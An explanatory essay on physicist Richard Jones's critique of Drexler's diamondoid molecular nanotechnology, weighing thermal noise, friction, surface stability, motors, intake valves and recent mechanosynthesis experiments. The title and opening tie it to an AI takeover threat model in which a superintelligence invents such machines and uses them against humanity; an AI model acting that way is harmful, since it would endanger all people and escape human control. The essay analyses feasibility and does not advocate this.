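# Richard A. L. Jones's case against molecular nanotechnology, and what it means for AI takeover scenarios

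## What Drexler proposed and what Jones disputes

Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things with programmable machines, built from rigid molecular parts, that would put every atom of a product in a chosen place. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has yet built such a machine. Richard A. L. Jones, a British physicist, is one of the few experimental scientists to have examined Drexler's technical case closely. He thinks that molecular-scale machines are possible, but that the ones that work will resemble living cells more than gearboxes. The dispute was originally about engineering, but it now bears on AI as well because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI,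 and others have argued that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could quickly invent Drexler's machines and use them against humanity.

### A factory made of molecules

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing reagents in a liquid, where they collide at random. They choose conditions that favor the reaction they want. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler (1992) instead proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to one spot on the workpiece, so that a bond could form only there. He studied diamondoid materials most closely. These are stiff, strongly bonded carbon structures resembling diamond.

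In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, themselves leading advocates of the diamondoid approach, reproduce Drexler's account of how a jointed arm would do this. A computer-controlled arm grips a molecular tool loaded with a few atoms. The arm leans the tool's tip against the workpiece, and the atoms transfer and bond to it. The spent tool goes back down a tube inside the arm, and a fresh one replaces it. The arm then shifts by a few atom-widths and repeats the process, performing about a million operations a second. Heat causes errors because it makes every part of the machine vibrate, and a tip that wanders too far may form a bond in the wrong place. Drexler made the arm short, thick and therefore stiff, to limit this movement, and he estimated that mistakes would then be as rare as one in a trillion.

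In *Nanosystems*, Drexler also designed, on paper, many of the mechanical parts that would work alongside the arm, including bearings, gears, cams, clutches, ratchets, pumps, electrostatic motors, and computers that send signals by sliding rods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the field as a possible source of catastrophic risk, listed the main performance figures he calculated. Computers could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second on one watt, electromechanical converters could handle more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, and production equipment could double the capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

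### From assemblers to nanofactories

A single arm would take far too long to build a large object. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, gave the example of a replacement pancreas. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells, so the organ has about 8 × 10²⁴ atoms. At one atom a second, building it would take roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁷ years, some eighteen million times the age of the universe. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would still need 250 billion years. Chris Phoenix, a later collaborator of Drexler's, calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that even a single gram would take more than a billion years at a million atoms a second.

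So the arms have to work in parallel, and finishing the pancreas in an hour would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ of them. Freitas and Merkle estimate that thousands of arms would fit in a cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Even at one thousand per cubic micron, the whole set would occupy little more than two cubic centimetres, not counting power, cooling and plumbing. The pancreas is only an illustration, and Drexler would not have chosen it. He told Open Philanthropy that building "atom by atom" was a technically inaccurate popularisation, and that his proposal does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

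In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that the quadrillions of arms would come from assemblers, nanoscale devices that could build other things of their own size, including more assemblers. If each assembler builds one copy of itself, their number doubles, and after 51 doublings a single assembler has become more than 2 × 10¹⁵. Drexler kept a version of the device in *Nanosystems*. Freitas and Merkle describe this "minimal" assembler as having about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and measuring about 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

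The doubling also led to the best-known fear about nanotechnology, that assemblers that could feed on ordinary matter in the environment might keep copying themselves until they had consumed the biosphere. Drexler himself raised this possibility and called it "grey goo", a phrase he has since regretted.

By the early 1990s Drexler had a different design, the nanofactory, in which no single machine can copy itself. Specialised devices sit along production lines inside a sealed box. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting stage captures the ones needed and orients them. Mills, which repeat one fixed operation, join the molecules into blocks of up to a micron. Programmable arms fit the blocks together into larger pieces, and larger arms then combine those pieces. Drexler calls this convergent assembly, and it needs few steps. If every stage joins a thousand pieces, ten stages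 can build a car from molecules. His worked example also has ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the one before. It would make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in about an hour.

The factory would itself weigh about a kilogram, so if it could make all its own components, it could produce a second factory in about an hour. The new design therefore still allows exponential growth, but without needing a replicator that can live in the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" because nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult extra engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He wished he had begun sooner with the picture of a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication, but he thought the chief danger was what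 people would deliberately do with the technology.

Jones also tells people to stop worrying about grey goo, but his reason is central to his dispute with Drexler. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argued that making grey goo would require out-engineering evolution, by producing a synthetic form of life better adapted to the Earth than natural life. He thought this would be unrealistic for the next twenty years, and probably for much longer, because biologists had a "parts list" for the cell but understood very little about how the parts work together.

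### Two readings of the living cell

Drexler and Jones start from the same evidence. Cells are full of molecular machines, so molecular machines are possible.

ATP synthase, one of Jones's examples, is a cluster of proteins set in a membrane. Protons flowing through the membrane turn a rotor, whose shaft distorts the surrounding proteins so that they bring together the ingredients of adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that fuels muscle contraction and many other processes. The ribosome is closer to a programmable factory. It makes proteins by joining amino acids in an order set by a strand of messenger RNA, where each group of three letters corresponds to one amino acid. Carrier molecules holding amino acids drift in at random, and a carrier stays in the entry site only if its own letters pair with those on the strand. The growing chain then transfers onto the new amino acid, the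 ribosome moves one step along the strand, and the empty carrier drops out. Freitas and Merkle give the speed in bacteria as 15 to 40 amino acids a second, with about one mistake in 2,000. By Drexler's figures, the arm he proposed would be tens of thousands of times faster and hundreds of millions of times more accurate.

The ribosome gives both sides some support. Freitas and Merkle consider it the only programmable positional assembler that now exists, because its reactions happen at one fixed site, in a digital sequence, with each part held in its carrier. Jones accepts that it "fulfils the functions expected of an artificial assembler". But its amino acids arrive by Brownian motion, the constant random movement that heat gives to small objects, rather than on a conveyor belt, and the finished protein folds into its working shape by itself. The ribosome itself also forms largely by self-assembly,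 as its proteins and RNA stick to one another in sequence.

Jones calls engineering in this style soft nanotechnology. It uses flexible molecules, self-assembly and random thermal motion, whether the materials come from a cell or from a chemist. Hard nanotechnology is the attempt to scale mechanical engineering down to rigid nanoscale parts. The soft approach has already produced modest working devices. In *The slow road to digital matter*, a post from about 2025 on his blog Soft Machines, Jones points to the structures that the chemist Ned Seeman and his successors made from DNA, and to the particles that carried messenger RNA into cells in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines.

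Drexler makes an intuitive case that engineers should be able to do much better than biology. Evolution produced the ribosome by blind search, using only soft, unpromising materials, while engineers have diamond and can plan. Jones replied in Physics World that this comparison overlooks what evolution was optimising for. At the scale of a protein, everything shakes and surfaces cling to each other, and billions of years of selection have produced machines that exploit both effects. Random motion brings the parts together and stickiness holds them in place. A rigid machine has to resist both effects or shut them out.

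On this view, the cell proves that the goal is attainable but does not support the mechanical route. That seems right, but it does not show that the mechanical route fails. Evolution can reach only what small changes to earlier organisms allow, so the absence of diamond gears in nature is weak evidence about how they would perform. To show that the mechanical route fails, Jones needs arguments about the gears themselves.

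### What Jones claims, and what he concedes

Jones came to all this as an experimental polymer physicist, first at Sheffield and later at Manchester. He made his case at length in a book, *Soft Machines: Nanotechnology and Life* (2004), and has continued it on a blog, also called Soft Machines. He has not been a hostile outsider. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he called himself both a fan and a critic of Drexler, then corrected this to a critic of many of Drexler's fans. (Drexler founded the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.)

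Jones's best-known statement of his case is a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, part of a special report on the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes technological change run away. Jones takes up the hope that swarms of nanobots will end scarcity, repair the body and perhaps copy minds into computers, and he traces it to Drexler's rigid cogs and gears. He grants that the cell seems to vindicate the idea, but objects that its surroundings have nothing in common with those of bridges and engines: water behaves like thick molasses, Brownian motion makes every component flex and stretch, and whatever comes close tends to stick. Nobody knows, he writes, whether complex rigid mechanisms could survive there, and if they work only in a cold vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". He still holds to some of the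 radical goals, but expects engineers to reach them, if at all, by different and longer routes. He does not expect the transformation foreseen by believers in the singularity to happen within the next century.

In an early blog post on Soft Machines, *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones says that people can make functional machines that operate on the level of single molecules. He adds that Drexler's way is obviously not the only one, since cells do it differently. He finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* that would quickly invalidate it, and calls it a carefully written book whose proposals "do not obviously break physical laws". *Spectrum*'s contents page later advertised his article with the claim that the robots it discussed "violate the laws of physics", but Jones had not written that, as Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* pointed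 out at the time.

Jones accepts that Drexler made plausible estimates with the best tools of his day, but says that parts of the picture need revising because nanoscale science has since moved on. His more serious objection is that many vital components remain "black boxes", meaning that Drexler says what they must do but has not worked out how they would do it. In the interview, Jones gives the example of the motor that drives many of the moving parts, which Drexler never modelled down to individual atoms. Jones concludes that diamondoid nanotechnology, even if physics permits it, will be "very much more difficult to implement than its proponents think". He also doubts that it would be worth the effort, because the strength of diamond matters little in computing, energy and medicine, where he expects nanotechnology to have its largest effects.

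This thesis is more modest than the phrase on the contents page, and harder to settle. A single calculation could refute a claim of impossibility, but how difficult something is depends on how many of the black boxes can be filled with something that works, and on who is trying to fill them, and Jones had human laboratories in mind. Readers challenged him over the *Spectrum* piece in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on Soft Machines. He replied that his main target was the mechanical vision of nanotechnology, and that he could see how someone might construct a singularity without it.

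Jones's view matters to claims about superintelligence. An AI might fill in missing designs far faster than people can, but if the trouble comes from "taking the wrong lessons from biology", as he put it in Soft Machines, "it's not clear that AI will help".

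## Whether rigid nanomachines could work in warm, wet surroundings

Jones set out his arguments about the gears themselves in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a blog post that he dates to 2005. Five of the challenges concern whether the machines would work, and the sixth concerns how anyone would get from today's laboratories to the first one. For each, he suggests research that could begin to answer it. In the comments, Jones compared the list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would recommend rejecting it but would give the applicants $2 million and two years to make progress on his objections.

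The most direct reply to Jones came after his *Spectrum* article, in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008), a letter that the magazine did not print. Freitas and Merkle made nine brief points and called the problems "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones answered the points one by one in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* in February 2009.

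### The water outside

Jones's comparison of water to molasses is about the balance between inertia and drag. Physicists express that balance as the Reynolds number, ρvL/η, where ρ is the density of the fluid, v the swimmer's speed, L its length and η the fluid's viscosity. The number is about two million for a person two metres long swimming at a metre a second, and about 0.00003 for a bacterium a micron long swimming at 30 microns a second. A person who stops kicking glides on for a while, but a bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest in less than a hundredth of a nanometre, a small fraction of the width of an atom.

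An exposed gear or flywheel could not coast in such a fluid, and nearby surfaces and proteins would stick to it. Freitas and Merkle answer that the gears would sit inside sealed housings. That seems a good answer on viscosity, since drag would then act only on the outside of the machine. They also objected to comparing a nanorobot to a rubber clock bouncing in a clothes dryer, where inertia and gravity dominate. Jones granted that the image was strained, but said this only showed how foreign the nanoscale is to our intuitions.

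A housing keeps out water but not heat, and it does not stabilize an inherently unstable part.

### Surfaces that rearrange

An atom inside a diamond has bonds to four neighbours, but an atom at a freshly cut surface is missing at least one of them. The surface layer often shifts into a new pattern to compensate, which surface scientists call reconstruction. This affects only a thin layer of a large crystal, but that layer makes up most of a gear a few nanometres across. Jones worries that designers drew such gears with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Many of the proposed parts also have heavily strained bonds.

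A part can be useful without being in its most stable form. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. But the energy barrier holding the part in shape must be high enough to withstand heat and the machine's own motion.

Freitas and Merkle replied that most nanodiamonds do not turn to graphite if they are properly passivated, with hydrogen or some other atom capping the loose bonds. Jones cited 2003 quantum simulations by Jean-Yves Raty and colleagues, in which "ideally terminated" diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged spontaneously at low temperature.

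This evidence is weaker than it looks. "Ideally terminated" seems to mean cut cleanly from the crystal, with no hydrogen cap. Raty and Galli (2005), in *Optical properties and structure of nanodiamonds*, report that the reconstructions occur when the particles lose their hydrogen. In the calculations in *Superior Hardness and Stiffness of Diamond Nanoparticles* (2020), large-scale rearrangement in bare carbon particles likewise results from unsatisfied bonds at the surface. However, Chang, Dwyer and colleagues, in *Size dependent surface reconstruction in detonation nanodiamonds*, used electron microscopy and did find reconstruction in real diamonds smaller than three nanometres, to a degree that depended on size and shape.

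Adamantane shows that not all tiny diamonds fall apart. Its ten carbon atoms form a cage with the same arrangement as in diamond, and hydrogen caps every loose bond. It occurs naturally in petroleum, and it melts at about 270 °C and recrystallises without becoming graphite. But adamantane is compact and almost free of strain. Jones told a commenter that he expected the limits to apply to shapes that depart from simple compact clusters, and gears and bearings have such shapes.

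The proponents treat this as an open question. In the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, Freitas, Merkle and others ask whether the small diamondoid parts "commonly envisioned" are stable or rearrange, and accept that the usual modelling software cannot tell. So hydrogen caps probably solve the problem in the case Jones cited, but each shape of strained part needs its own quantum calculations.

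### Thermal noise

Heat makes every part of a machine jitter. For a part that behaves like a spring of stiffness s, the average energy stored in it, ½sx², equals ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The typical displacement is therefore x = √(kT/s). At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre then jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, a small distance compared with the size of an atom. At 0.1 newtons per metre, the jitter is about 0.2 nanometres, longer than the 0.154-nanometre bond between carbon atoms in diamond.

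Stiffness depends on shape as well as material. If a diamond rod one nanometre thick and ten nanometres long is clamped at one end and bends like an ordinary beam, its free end has a stiffness of only about 0.25 newtons per metre, and thermal motion displaces it by about 0.13 nanometres. A rod twice as thick is sixteen times stiffer and moves a quarter as far. Drexler designed his manipulator arm to be short and thick for this reason, and Jones agrees that the resulting error at the tip can be less than the diameter of an atom.

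Jones does not think this is enough. He points out that in *Nanosystems* Drexler applied the noise calculation to just one design, the positioning arm, while a working factory has many parts that must mesh. He also noticed that simulations made with software from the company Nanorex held the machines in place at fixed points. In a real device, the mountings would wobble too. He asked for a simulation of a fairly complex machine at a realistic temperature, with both the mechanism and its supports free to shake.

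Freitas and Merkle say only in their letter that diamondoid motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to operate. Jones agreed, but added that the difficulty is that noise would probably harm them. Jacob Rintamaki offers a better defence in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), a sympathetic reading of Drexler's book. He thinks Drexler had already dealt rigorously with positional uncertainty.

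Experiments also show that thermal motion does not rule out atomic positioning. Scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip over a surface, have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. But the microscope's frame is a large, solid object, and the tip can work slowly. A nanofactory arm would have a frame made of parts as small as itself, and it would need to operate a million times a second.

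### Friction

Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so friction matters more for them than for large machines. In Jones's account, friction at this scale arises whenever bonds stretch so far that they no longer behave as ideal springs. Energy then leaks from the intended motion into random vibrations of the atoms, which are heat. Harrison, White and colleagues (1995), in *Investigation of the atomic-scale friction and energy dissipation in diamond*, saw this in simulations of two diamond surfaces, where sliding made the layers at the interface vibrate and rotate.

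Jones expects friction between clean diamond surfaces to be very low by everyday standards. But he compared Drexler's estimates with simulations that Judith Harrison and colleagues published in 1992, and found the estimates "much too low". In those simulations, friction hardly changed with sliding speed over the speeds tested. This matters because running a machine slowly to reduce heating works much better if drag falls as the machine slows down. Heat from friction would also make unstable surfaces more likely to rearrange.

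Freitas and Merkle replied by citing superlubricity, an effect in which two rigid surfaces slide almost freely because their atoms don't line up and the forward and backward pushes largely cancel. Experiments had already demonstrated the effect. Jones accepted this but said it requires rigid surfaces. Although a large block of diamond is very stiff, he thought small diamondoid parts at 300 K would be "rather floppy". He wanted to see simulations of friction in properly designed machinery.

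Nine years after the letter, Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, simulated something close to what he had asked for. Hogg was affiliated with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle also worked. The simulated rotor is a small piece of diamond hung between two supports, with a single carbon bond at each end as an axle, so it has no sliding surfaces. In a vacuum at 300 K, its drag was 120 times lower than that of one carbon nanotube turning inside another. If nothing drove it, the rotor would lose most of its spin in about 70 nanoseconds, compared with 2.4 nanoseconds for the nanotube.

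Whether this is good enough depends on speed. The simulated rotor turned about 16 billion times a second, and the whole joint fills roughly 200 cubic nanometres. A cubic centimetre packed with such joints would give off about 1.2 million watts, more than ten times what Drexler thought he could cool. At a billion turns a second, closer to the speeds he had in mind, the heat drops to about 5,000 watts, because in Hogg and colleagues' model it falls with the square of the speed. At that speed, joints of the same size with 120 times the drag would give off nearly 600,000 watts, again too much to cool. On these numbers, friction limits the design but doesn't rule it out, and the choice of bearing matters a great deal.

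The simulation does not fully answer Jones's objection. Hogg and colleagues held some of the atoms in fixed positions, the shortcut he had criticised in the Nanorex work. They modelled one highly symmetrical joint with nothing driving it, and they say nobody can yet make it. A more recent simulation study of carbon surfaces rubbing together, *Role of Characteristic Length Scale in Interface Graphitization-Induced Wear Resistance* (2026), does not fully answer the objection either. It uses a diamond slider about 3.5 nanometres wide, which is the right size for a machine part, but treats the slider as perfectly rigid, so it cannot show what happens when a floppy part slides.

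### The unfinished motor

Drexler's high power densities depend on an electrostatic motor he sketched in *Nanosystems*. Jones describes it as a Van de Graaff generator run backwards. Charge carried around a rotor would do mechanical work, whereas the generator uses mechanical work to carry charge. The rotor would pick up charge through successive electrical contacts between materials that hold electrons with different strengths.

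The contacts are the hard part of the motor, because metal surfaces that touched would stick together at once. The design therefore leaves a tiny gap and relies on electrons tunnelling across it. As a rule of thumb, the tunnelling current changes tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre change in the gap. A jitter of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by a factor of about 1.6, which a motor could perhaps tolerate, but a jitter of 0.2 nanometres would change it by a factor of about 100. Thermal noise is therefore a problem for the motor too, and its metal parts again raise the question of whether their surfaces would be stable. Jones asked for someone to specify the materials, work out the design atom by atom and test it.

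Freitas and Merkle's letter does not supply that design. One reader of Jones's post suggested replacing rotation with an electrostatic switch that flips a lever between two positions, which might be easier. In 2024 Rintamaki wrote that mechanosynthesised motors do not exist, and that the molecular motors chemists have made by ordinary synthesis perform far worse than Drexler's would.

Freitas and Merkle blame gaps of this kind on a lack of funding. They wrote that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years" of intense research because nobody had funded it adequately. Jones found this hard to reconcile with their careers, since both had held research posts in which they worked on it. He also pointed to the large body of work on moving single atoms that followed Don Eigler's experiment of 1990. Freitas and Merkle still have a point, because moving atoms around on a surface is different from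 designing a motor. In about 2025 Jones wrote on Soft Machines that he did not think there had been much progress on any of the six challenges.

### Getting molecules in and out

The inside of a nanofactory is supposed to be what Drexler calls a eutactic environment, where every molecule is one that the designer put there. The tools are highly reactive, so a stray water or oxygen molecule would bond to whatever it touched and could permanently ruin the mechanism. But the nanofactory has to take in raw materials and release products without letting stray molecules in. Jones calls this the feed-through problem, and he expects trouble because the connections to the outside are what usually fail in laboratory vacuum systems.

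Drexler sketched a mill that would admit selected molecules. The main argument that it could work is that membrane pumps in cells do something similar. Jones doubts that these pumps are a fair precedent, since they work by flexing. They also make mistakes, some of which a cell can tolerate. A calcium pump, for example, distinguishes calcium from sodium fairly well but not perfectly.

If an arm uses a million molecules a second and its intake admits one wrong molecule in a billion, a contaminant arrives about every 17 minutes. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimated that an exposed reactive site would survive for roughly the same time in a good laboratory vacuum. Sorting in stages would make contamination much rarer. If four gates each passed one wrong molecule in a thousand and their errors were independent, together they would pass one in a trillion, or about one every twelve days. Jones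 had asked for a molecular design for such a gate made from rigid parts, but nobody in this exchange produced one.

Freitas and Merkle remarked that most manufactured objects are made in a controlled environment unlike the one where people use them. Jones thought this fair up to a point. A computer chip made in ultra-clean conditions works in an ordinary office because its makers can seal it completely and only electrical signals need to pass in and out. But a medical nanobot would have to exchange molecules with the blood.

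Blood poses a further problem because its proteins stick to most surfaces. Freitas and Merkle answered that engineers can control how strongly proteins adhere, and that diamond particles are inert and biocompatible. Jones replied that protein-repelling polymer coatings work well in the test tube but much less well in the body, which clears even "stealth" drug capsules fairly quickly. He also cited measurements of proteins adsorbing to diamond-like films. These films are compatible with blood because they attract albumin, a common blood protein, more than fibrinogen, which helps form clots. Most of that work used amorphous or polycrystalline films, but Jones saw no reason why a single crystal would behave differently. A coat of albumin might not harm the patient, but it could easily block an intake a few nanometres wide.

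### A factory in the cold

Most of these problems would be easier to manage in a cold vacuum. Cooling a machine from 300 K to 4 K cuts its thermal jitter almost ninefold, and a vacuum removes the water and proteins.

Jones's "virtually nil" verdict on machines that work only in extreme cold and vacuum is right for medical nanobots, since doctors can't cool a patient to 4 K. But it is much too strong for manufacturing. A factory can maintain its own cold and vacuum, take in already purified feedstock, and send finished goods out through an airlock. Chipmakers already carry out many steps in vacuum chambers, and the chips work in ordinary air. If a cold nanofactory could make better chips, they would be valuable even if none of its machinery could survive outside.

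Keeping nanomachines cold would take energy. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from 4 K, and real ones need several times more. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal figure is about three joules. The expense of refrigeration would probably rule out making cheap bulk goods in a factory at 4 K, but not products worth thousands of dollars a gram. Cooling can also increase friction, as it did for some directions of sliding in the 1992 diamond simulations.

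The most relevant recent experiments, by CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, took place at 4 K. They used an upside-down version of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface by measuring the tunnelling current to a sharp tip. In this version, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips and work on a flat silicon chip held above them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes removing single hydrogen atoms with such a molecule. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports adding carbon to a clean silicon surface and removing silicon atoms.

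Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, went furthest in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They pressed pairs of carbon atoms onto prepared sites, arranged nine pairs in an X, and extended some pairs into four-atom chains. The tool that carries each pair is a modified adamantane. Success rates ranged from 84 to 97 percent, depending on the step, so a four-step sequence that built an eight-atom pattern would succeed about 70 percent of the time. In 9 of 351 attempts the tool pulled off a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead, and the team lists sideways flexibility in the tool as one possible cause.

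These results are evidence against the idea that mechanical bond-making is impractical in principle, but they do not settle any of Jones's first five challenges. The structures have no moving parts, so they do not test friction or a motor, and they sit on a large silicon chip rather than in a tiny free-standing machine. The results also do not yet show that the products could survive warming. Cowie and colleagues saw no change in their carbon pairs over days to weeks, but kept them at 4 K throughout.

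## Whether what physics allows can be built, and how soon

Jones and Drexler agree that no known law of physics forbids diamondoid machines, although the line on *Spectrum*'s contents page suggests otherwise. Proponents tend not to distinguish this claim from three others. These are that somebody has a design that would work, that there is a way to build it starting from today's tools, and that this will happen soon.

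Jones disputes those three. On design, he points to gaps such as the unfinished motor and the missing intake valve. He questions the route in the last of his six challenges. On timing, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, had called a working fabricator within a decade "plausible". Around the end of 2004, Jones replied in Soft Machines that this would be highly implausible even if scientists already understood everything they needed to. No one built a fabricator in the decade that followed.

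In the comments, he added that an engineer should also compare diamondoid machines with whatever technology exists when they arrive, which might be many decades away. He did not expect the machines to be the better option. That comparison is useful to an investor, but it is irrelevant to whether the machines would work.

### Two routes to the first factory

Proponents disagree about how to start. Freitas and Merkle want to begin with diamond, using a scanning probe microscope to build the first small diamondoid parts. They would use those parts to make better tools, then multiply the tools until millions of production lines run at once. By 2007, according to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory*, the group had worked out 65 reaction sequences using nine kinds of tool tip. In theory, the set can build diamond and graphene, and can also make and recharge the tips. They wrote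 a full development programme in 2008, but it came out only in 2025, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap*.

Drexler prefers to start with proteins. In 1981 he argued that people who could design proteins could build molecular machinery that holds reactive groups in exact positions. Such machines would work in water and join small building blocks into stiffer materials. The next generation of machines would be made of those materials, and so on towards something like diamond. Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* outlines the early part of this path, from today's engineered proteins to self-assembled "molecular 3D printers" with frameworks, motors and moving parts.

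Jones doesn't object to the early part, which is close to his own soft nanotechnology. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he objects to the later step from soft machines to hard ones. That step means moving between two incompatible environments and two incompatible ways of designing things, and he writes, "I simply don't see how it could happen". Most proteins hold their shape only in water, and many work by flexing. A tool for building diamond needs a rigid mount, and water would ruin its reactive tip. So the last soft machine would have to build the first hard one in a place where one of them could not function.

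Chris Phoenix partly answered this in the comments on Soft Machines. He pointed out that *Nanosystems* also sketches ways to build strongly bonded solids in solution, and to fold a polymer into shape and then lock it with extra bonds. Some support also comes from diatoms, microscopic algae that grow glass shells in water, though without placing every atom. Jones's objection is therefore strong against a single leap from protein to diamond, but weaker against a series of small steps in which each material is a little stiffer than the last. At some point, though, the construction has to move out of water, and Jones asked for a concrete proposal for how to do that.

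### Moriarty's objection

The direct route avoids that crossing, but its chemistry has to work from the start. The route's most persistent critic was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probes. He and Phoenix exchanged long letters about a proposal by Freitas, and Moriarty repeated his main points in the comments on Soft Machines.

He thought that Drexler and his followers were designing from the top down. They specified arms, mills and assembly lines, and assumed that the underlying reactions, which he called the "machine language" of mechanosynthesis, would do what the design required. A software engineer can work like this because somebody else has already made the processor work, but nobody had made the basic reactions of mechanosynthesis work. When Phoenix suggested that the choice of chemistry doesn't matter much for many applications,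 Moriarty replied that every candidate material would have its own surface problems.

He acknowledged that hydrogen-capped diamond, Drexler's main example, is one of the few surfaces that keep a regular pattern and have no loose bonds, and that Freitas and Merkle had done "some nice theoretical quantum chemistry" on individual steps. But he thought they had no coherent strategy for carrying those steps out. Fifteen years after Eigler first positioned single atoms, nobody had demonstrated even one mechanosynthetic step of the kind described in *Nanosystems*, and Moriarty didn't know of any group trying to.

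He then tried it himself, in experiments that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported from 2008 to 2013. The Nanofactory Collaboration says the experiments had $3 million in funding and were meant to build the first tool tips using reactions the Collaboration had proposed.

### From xenon atoms to carbon chains

The laboratory record begins in 1989, when Don Eigler of IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms on a very cold nickel surface, a method he published in 1990. Xenon barely reacts with anything, so his microscope tip slid loosely held atoms into place without making chemical bonds.

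Cowie and colleagues cite several later steps. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used a microscope tip to take molecules through every stage of a chemical reaction. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface by touch, into a silicon crystal. Using mechanical force alone, they pulled out a chosen atom and put an atom back into the hole. This experiment shows that the general idea was sound, but it doesn't refute Moriarty's remark, which was about the carbon-building steps in *Nanosystems*. By 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues were making patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between tip and surface.

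Researchers using an ordinary microscope tip seldom know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. The Ottawa group's inverted microscope avoids this problem because each tool is a molecule that chemists have synthesised to order. They can change one atom in it and see what happens.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* describes such a test. The tool presses a pair of carbon atoms onto bare silicon, where they bond, and then pulls back. The result depends on which bond breaks. In the original tool, a germanium atom held the carbon pair. The tool left the carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, but many of the others tore out a silicon atom instead. The chemists then replaced the germanium with carbon, which binds the pair more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. The team used it to remove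 about ten atoms in sequence. It could also pick up silicon atoms that had come loose, which is a first, simple kind of error correction.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the Ottawa papers begin to settle whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions without the water and enzymes that biology uses. For a few reactions on silicon, the papers do settle this. They also show progress on the sixth of Jones's six challenges, so his remark of about 2025 that he had not seen much progress on any of them is out of date for that one. As part of that challenge, he had asked proponents to work with probe microscopists to overcome the experimental problems, and Freitas and Merkle have done so.

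Experiments still fall far short of the reliability and speed Drexler proposed. A hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of 3 or 4 percent, while Drexler's figure for his arm was one error in a trillion. Cowie and colleagues placed single carbon pairs successfully 93 percent of the time. At that rate, a hundred steps in a row would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. They also brought the surfaces together in increments of 50 trillionths of a metre and stopped to take an image after each one, whereas Drexler's arm would perform a million operations a second.

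Automation should speed up the work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But the direct route still has no tested way of going from one microscope to a million. In Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Damian Allis, a member of the Ottawa team, limits the near-term applications he explores to structures with "no moving parts".

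### Protein design and the soft route

The protein route stalled for decades because designing proteins was very hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a designer must find a sequence that folds into the desired shape. Drexler (2024) argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that AI has removed this obstacle. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. Diffusion models, which start from a random arrangement and refine it step by step, can propose shapes that have never existed in nature.

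Since then, researchers have moved towards designing proteins that carry out tasks. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that split a type of chemical bond in a multi-step reaction. In the same year Tanja Kortemme's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, reported designed proteins that switch between two shapes. A molecular assembler would need both abilities, because it would have to hold reactive groups in the right places and move.

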